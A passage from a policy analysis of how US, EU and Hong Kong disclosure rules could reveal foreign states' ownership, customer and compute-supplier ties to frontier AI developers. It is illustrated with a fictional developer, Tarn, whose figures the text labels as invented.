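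FOCI files are also mostly closed to the public, because agencies can withhold companies' answers as confidential business information. An official might therefore know that two funds from one country together own 6% of a developer, while the developer's other shareholders don't know about either stake.

Companies will probably reveal more to officials if competitors cannot read their answers. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials asked the right questions or treated an ally's fund too leniently. A developer may tell CFIUS about a worrying tie without telling its customers or employees.

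Lobbying records are public, but the ownership threshold for naming a foreign investor is high. A lobbyist who registers with the Clerk of the House must identify any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of the client, or that largely directs or pays for the lobbying. At Anthropic's first-day closing price, a 20% stake would have cost about $257 billion. A Gulf fund with a much smaller holding would not appear on the form, even if it would benefit from the policies the developer was lobbying for.

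### What state funds publish

Anthropic's listing should soon make some of the funds' holdings public through Form 13F. Investment managers file this form with the SEC every quarter if they control at least $100 million of US-listed shares. The form lists the number and value of their shares in each company, including stakes below 5%. Foreign managers with enough of a connection to the United States must also file, and PIF, Temasek and Mubadala already do.

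The first Form 13F reports likely to include Anthropic will show holdings on 31 December 2026 and are due in mid-February 2027. If MGX files, its report will show the size of its Class A holding, which is now only estimated. But Form 13F does not cover private companies, so it will not show MGX's stake in OpenAI. It also omits unlisted shares, including Anthropic's Class N. Managers can sometimes ask the SEC to delay publication of a holding, and a fund that invests through someone else's vehicle may not have to report the shares.

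The Santiago Principles are 24 voluntary principles on how sovereign funds are run. Funds from more than 20 countries agreed on them in 2008, with help from the International Monetary Fund, when Western governments were worried that the funds might invest for political reasons. A fund that follows them should publish its purpose, how it is independent of its government, and its general approach to voting its shares. It should also disclose any reasons it invests other than financial return, and avoid using privileged information or improper government influence to compete with private companies.

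GIC, Temasek and QIA were among the funds behind the 2008 agreement. Mubadala later joined the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, whose members endorse the principles. Saudi Arabia was only an observer in the original negotiations. MGX, which Mubadala co-founded, is not known to have adopted the principles itself. HUMAIN and G42 are operating companies, so rules written for sovereign funds do not suit them well.

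Even a fund that fully complied with the principles would not have to list its investments or describe its government's other dealings with the same companies. Members mostly assess their own compliance, and the forum cannot fine a fund that falsely claims to be independent. The principles are still useful as a public commitment. For example, if documents later showed that a fund had pressed a developer to drop a critical report, they would be evidence that the fund had broken its promise to disclose its non-financial aims.

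### AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require them to identify their shareholders or suppliers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document details such as a model's design, training data and energy use, but not to list their investors.

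New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, including details of their ownership. The requirement takes effect in January 2027 and applies to private companies too, so OpenAI could have to tell a regulator things it does not have to tell investors.

The statement will be most useful if the office finds out who is behind the names on the share register. If the office accepted a 5% threshold for each investor, it would probably learn no more about MGX or GIC than readers of Anthropic's prospectus do. An ownership statement would also leave out G42's data centre in Abu Dhabi and ADNOC's purchases, since neither is a shareholding in OpenAI.

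### Hong Kong's approach to customers and suppliers

Companies that list in Hong Kong must disclose how much of their revenue comes from their five largest customers combined, and how much of their purchases come from their five largest suppliers. They also give separate figures for the largest customer and the largest supplier. Zhipu's prospectus contained these figures for each period from 2022 to the first half of 2025. Companies generally do not have to name the customers and suppliers, and many prospectuses identify them only by letters.

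For measuring dependence, the most useful part of the rule is that a company must disclose whether any director, or any shareholder with more than 5% of its shares, has an interest in one of its five largest customers or suppliers. Suppose a state fund owns 6% of a developer and part of the company that rents the developer a data centre. If that company is among the developer's five largest suppliers, the developer must disclose the fund's interest in it. American ownership tables and customer disclosures do not show such links.

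The Hong Kong rule would reveal some of Anthropic's ties but not others. Anthropic could leave out details about its customers, because its five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue and the rule exempts companies below 30%. The rule would reveal more about suppliers, because Anthropic's purchases are much more concentrated. It would cover Amazon and Google even though their shares carry no votes, since it counts all issued shares. But it would leave out GIC's interest in the company that will lease data centres to Anthropic, because GIC owns less than 5%.

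Hong Kong also requires more disclosure about who buys shares in an IPO. A prospectus there must name each cornerstone investor, one that agrees in advance to buy a set amount, and state how much it has committed. MiniMax's prospectus named the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another of the emirate's sovereign funds, as one. When MGX bought shares in Anthropic's IPO, neither MGX nor Anthropic had to disclose how many.

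### Arguments against fuller disclosure

Developers could object that publishing their contracts would help competitors. A supplier could also demand a higher price if it learned that a developer had no other source of compute for the next year. These are good reasons to keep prices and replacement plans confidential, but weaker reasons to withhold a state's overall share of a developer's compute supply. A developer could report that companies under one government supplied 10% to 20% of its compute without revealing what it paid any of them.

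After the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres, a developer would have good reason not to publish which building trains its newest model. It could still report the country and roughly what share of its compute is there, and give the addresses only to officials.

A developer may also be unable to identify its investors and customers. Special-purpose vehicles hide investors, and cloud companies sell Anthropic's models to customers Anthropic may know little about. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, which suggests how hard it can be to police who uses its models. The duty to disclose ownership would therefore work better if it fell on state investors, as it does under Schedule 13D. The developer could report what it knows about customers and suppliers after reasonable checks.

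Wider disclosure seems to pose only a modest risk of driving these funds away over privacy. MGX publicised its own gain on Anthropic, and several sovereign funds already file Form 13F. A fund might be more reluctant to publish its side agreements, but those documents would best show whether it had bought influence.

American law already requires some companies to report government ownership, however small. Foreign companies listed in the United States must disclose the percentage of their shares that their home governments own if American inspectors cannot properly check their auditors. Congress introduced this rule in 2020, mainly because of Chinese companies. A similar rule for frontier developers would be harder to follow because it would cover many governments, but a low threshold, such as 1%, would spare developers from tracing every small purchase on the stock market.

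A more basic objection is that securities law is the wrong tool. It requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a political concession can be too small to matter to shareholders even if it could matter a great deal to dissidents whose surveillance the developer decided not to report. If the aim is to protect the public, an AI law or a condition of government contracts would probably work better, because lawmakers could choose thresholds based on political influence and cover private developers as well as listed ones.

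## The tests applied to one developer

Tarn is a fictional AI developer, and all the figures about it are invented. It is an American company listed on a US stock exchange, with a single class of shares, each carrying one vote. Each year it earns $20 billion in revenue and spends $15 billion on compute. Six bodies belonging to one foreign state have ties to it.

| State body | Tie to Tarn | Share of Tarn's total | Yearly amount |
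|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | Shareholder | 3% of votes | None |
| Fund B | Shareholder | 3% of votes | None |
| Data-centre company that Fund A owns | Supplier | 14% of compute | $2.1bn |
| Ministry | Customer | 4% of revenue | $800m |
| Airline | Customer | 4% of revenue | $800m |
| Telecom company | Customer | 4% of revenue | $800m |

### Each tie on its own

If Tarn judges each tie separately, it has to publish almost nothing. Neither fund holds more than the 5% above which Tarn would have to name it in the ownership table, and no customer accounts for as much as 10% of revenue. The data-centre company is not a related party, because its owner has only 3% of the votes and no seat on Tarn's board. The $120,000 threshold for related-party deals applies only when a related person has an interest in the deal, so it doesn't cover the company's contract, which is worth 17,500 times that amount.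 Tarn probably wouldn't have to file the contract either, because it supplies 14% of Tarn's compute, which is not the major part.

The result would be different if Tarn had Anthropic's share structure. The founders' Class F share carries just over half the votes, so a fund with 3% of all the votes would hold about 6% of the Class A shares, and the company would have to name both funds.

### The ties grouped by state

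Together, the state's bodies hold 6% of Tarn's votes and provide 12% of its revenue and 14% of its compute. Existing rules could reveal each figure, but only under certain conditions.

| Figure | Rule | When the rule would reveal it | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of votes | Ownership table and Schedule 13D or 13G | One body controls both funds' shares, or the funds act together | The public |
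| 6% of votes | FOCI form | Tarn wants classified work | The US government |
| 12% of revenue | ASC 280 | The three customers count as one | The public, without the customer's name |
| 14% of compute | Item 404 | The state, or the two funds as a group, count as a holder of more than 5% | The public, as a dollar amount |
| 14% of compute | ASC 275 | Losing the supplier within a year is reasonably possible and would be severely disruptive | The public, perhaps without the percentage |
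| Payments behind all three | EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Tarn buys a large European company | The European Commission |

Whether anyone must report the funds' combined 6% stake depends on who decides how the funds vote. If the state's finance ministry can instruct both funds, it is the beneficial owner of all the shares and must report them. If each fund's managers decide for themselves, nobody has to report. CFIUS would not require a filing in either case, because 6% is far below its 25% threshold.

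Whether Tarn must disclose its compute contract also depends on whether the two funds count as one holder. If they do, Tarn must report the contract, because Fund A owns the data-centre company that supplies the compute. If the contract is a lease with five years left, the reported value would be $10.5 billion. If Fund B then cut its stake from 3% to 1.9%, the combined holding would fall to 4.9%. Tarn would no longer have to report the deal under this rule in later years, although it would still get 14% of its compute from the same company.

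ASC 275, an American accounting standard on risks and uncertainties, deals more directly with reliance on a supplier. It requires a company to describe a concentration that exposes it to severe disruption in the near term. Companies must assume that any customer might leave within a year, but they need not assume this of suppliers. Tarn's managers would therefore have to judge how likely the state was to withdraw, and could reasonably decide that withdrawal was too unlikely to mention.

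The 12% is the figure most likely to become public, because ASC 280 would require Tarn to combine its three 4% customers if it knew that one government controlled them. Tarn might still find grounds to separate them, for example if the ministry belonged to the national government and the airline and telecom company to a regional one. The accounting firm EY's guide to the standard, *Segment reporting* (2026), treats the US federal government and a US state as two customers. If Tarn could treat the foreign governments the same way, it would have customers of 4% and 8% and report neither. The total would also fall to 8% if the state owned only 40% of the telecom company and Tarn concluded that this was not control. The international standard, IFRS 8, would leave Tarn even more room for judgement.

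ASC 280 also requires a company to separately disclose its revenue from any foreign country where the amount is material, and EY suggests presuming that anything above 10% of total revenue is material. An outsider who saw that an unnamed customer provided 12% of revenue and one country provided 13% could guess who the customer was.

The same rule requires companies to report physical assets by country, because they cannot easily move them if a government turns hostile. EY would generally include a leased building. If Tarn leased the data centre in the state's territory, the lease might appear under that country's name, but if it bought the same capacity as a cloud service, it would have no asset to report. Companies have to provide these figures only once a year.

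Grouping related customers can change how dependent a company appears to be on one buyer. Cerebras (2026), a US AI chip company, disclosed that G42's share of its revenue fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. Another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provided 62% in 2025, bringing the two to 86%. Dagens PS's *Cerebras rusade 68 procent* described them as in practice a single buyer, the Abu Dhabi state. It also reported that CFIUS cleared G42's shareholding in March 2025 after G42 gave up its voting rights. G42 therefore had no votes in Cerebras for most of 2025, although the two Abu Dhabi institutions provided most of the company's revenue that year.

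Cerebras's investors could add the two percentages because both were public, but Tarn's investors could not do the same because companies do not have to disclose a 4% customer.

### The same totals with different facts

Suppose Tarn would lose $150 million, net of the rent it no longer paid, for every month without the state's computing capacity. Its total loss would depend on how long it took to replace the capacity and how much warning it had.

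If the data centre contains ordinary chips and other suppliers have room, Tarn might replace it in three months. If the replacement needs a new building with its own power supply, two years is more realistic. Even companies that make their own chips can struggle to find space for them. Dina (2026) reported in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* that a shortage of data-centre space had reduced Cerebras's margins.

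The table assumes that whoever can end the contract must give three months' notice, that the other side is bound for five more years, and that moving costs nothing.

| Time to replace the compute | Who can end the contract | Months without the capacity if the state withdraws | Cost to Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Either side | 0 | None |
| 24 months | Either side | 21 | $3.15bn |
| 24 months | Only the supplier | 21 | $3.15bn |
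| 24 months | Only Tarn | 0 | None |

The state supplies 14% of Tarn's compute in every row, but the possible loss ranges from nothing to $3.15 billion.

The two middle rows have the same cost, but Tarn is worse off when only the supplier can end the contract. If either side can, Tarn can quietly arrange a replacement over two years, give notice and move. If only the supplier can, Tarn still owes up to $10.5 billion, so arranging a replacement in advance would mean paying for both data centres.

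The last row is safe only if the state keeps to the contract. If the government cut off the building's electricity without warning, Tarn would be short of compute for the full 24 months and lose $3.6 billion.

How quickly the state could replace Tarn also matters. Suppose its ministry, airline and telecom company have built their services on Tarn's models, and would together lose $250 million for each month without an advanced model. If a competitor took a month to replace Tarn, a complete break would cost them $250 million. If it took a year, the break would cost them $3 billion, almost as much as the $3.15 billion Tarn could lose.

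Tarn gets 12% of its revenue from the state in both cases. A rule that treats this figure only as a sign of Tarn's dependence would overlook how heavily the customers can depend on Tarn. According to a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, reported by ITPro, 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Tarn could use this dependence as leverage only if its contracts let it suspend the service or it was willing to break them.

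### False alarms and missed cases

A rule that flagged any developer getting at least 10% of its compute from one state would flag Tarn in every row of the table. This would be a false alarm when Tarn can replace the capacity within the notice period. Officials would spend time on a supplier that could do little harm, and Tarn might pay more to buy from someone else.

The same rule could miss a much smaller supplier that mattered more. Suppose a state company runs the power connection to a campus that holds 30% of Tarn's chips. Tarn pays the company $150 million a year, only 1% of Tarn's compute spending. If the company cut the connection and Tarn needed a year to replace it, Tarn would lose the equivalent of 3.6 months of its total compute. It would lose slightly less, about 3.4 months' worth, if it lost the 14% supplier for two years.

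The carmaker Ford found both kinds of error among its own suppliers. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of Ford's supply network that removes one site at a time and calculates how many vehicle sales Ford would lose. Of the 4,534 sites, 2,773 had no effect on sales when removed, while 408 had a very large effect. The profit Ford would lose without a site was not correlated with how much it spent there. One of the risks was a cheap sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention.

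Ford had been monitoring more than 400 sites that posed little risk. The model also identified about 1,500 others that deserved more attention. These results are calculations, not records of real stoppages. Actual losses could be higher because the model assumed that Ford would respond to each disruption in the best possible way.

Unlike a flood, a hostile government could choose its timing and withdraw just before Tarn started training its next model. Tarn would therefore have to change the method to estimate the damage at its most vulnerable point in the year, which might be much greater than the average.

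### Replacement time and survival time

Simchi-Levi and colleagues used two measures that could be adapted for AI developers. Time to recover is how long a supplier takes to return to full operation after a disruption. Time to survive is how long a company that depends on the supplier can keep going without any loss of performance. If time to survive is longer than time to recover, the disruption does the company no harm.

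For Tarn, replacement time is more useful than recovery time, because a government that has withdrawn may never come back. Survival time also needs a looser definition, because Tarn cannot store unused computing time the way Ford can store parts. Unless Tarn has spare capacity, some of its work suffers immediately.

Tarn could protect its customers by cutting back on research. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers. If Tarn divided its compute similarly, it could lose 14% of it and still serve everyone, but its next model would be late.

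A simple alternative is to measure how many months Tarn's cash would last if the state withdrew completely. Suppose Tarn has $4.5 billion in cash and otherwise breaks even. Losing the compute costs it $150 million a month until it finds a replacement. Losing the three customers costs another $150 million a month, after savings, for the year it takes to replace them.

If Tarn can replace the compute in three months, it loses $450 million on compute and $1.8 billion on customers, together half its cash. If replacement takes 24 months, it spends $3.6 billion in the first year and its remaining $900 million in the next six months, so it runs out of money six months before the new capacity arrives.

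This measure predicts bankruptcy better than it shows independence. Tarn could make its money last longer by stopping all research, but few developers would do that to avoid a modest concession to a government. Its managers would probably give in long before the cash ran out, so 18 months overstates how long Tarn could resist.

Someone would have to check the estimates of replacement time. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warned that suppliers may be too optimistic about how quickly they can recover. Ford dealt with this by calculating survival times first and questioning suppliers closely only where survival time was short. Tarn could do the same and have an auditor check the few estimates that matter.

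The auditor could look for firm evidence, such as signed contracts and power connections with a completion date. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted similar facts about Anthropic, including how much of its 2027 and 2028 capacity was under contract or under construction, and when that capacity would have power. A trial move would be more convincing. If Tarn ran a tenth of the data centre's work elsewhere for a month, it would pay about $17.5 million for the extra capacity at current prices. But a successful trial would not prove that Tarn could find ten times as much capacity in an emergency.

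The estimate could also be wrong when Tarn needed to rely on it. If a war closed several data centres, their tenants would compete for the same spare capacity, and a three-month replacement might take a year. Some suppliers might be unable to sell to Tarn because of commitments to other customers. Cerebras, for example, has agreements, including one with OpenAI, that bar it from selling certain products and services to named competitors.

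Publishing a long replacement time would also help the landlord at the next renewal, even if Tarn gave only a range, such as "more than a year".

Measuring the risk costs much less than removing it. Keeping enough spare capacity to cover the state's 14% would cost Tarn about $2.1 billion a year and avoid a possible loss of $3.15 billion. On cost alone, this would make sense only if the chance of withdrawal were above about 67% a year.

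A longer notice period would be a better bargain. If the landlord agreed to give 24 months' notice in return for 3% more rent, or $63 million a year, Tarn would have time to replace the whole data centre before it lost access. The extra rent would therefore be worth paying if the chance of withdrawal were above 2% a year. The longer notice period would not protect Tarn from a government that ignored the contract and cut off the power.
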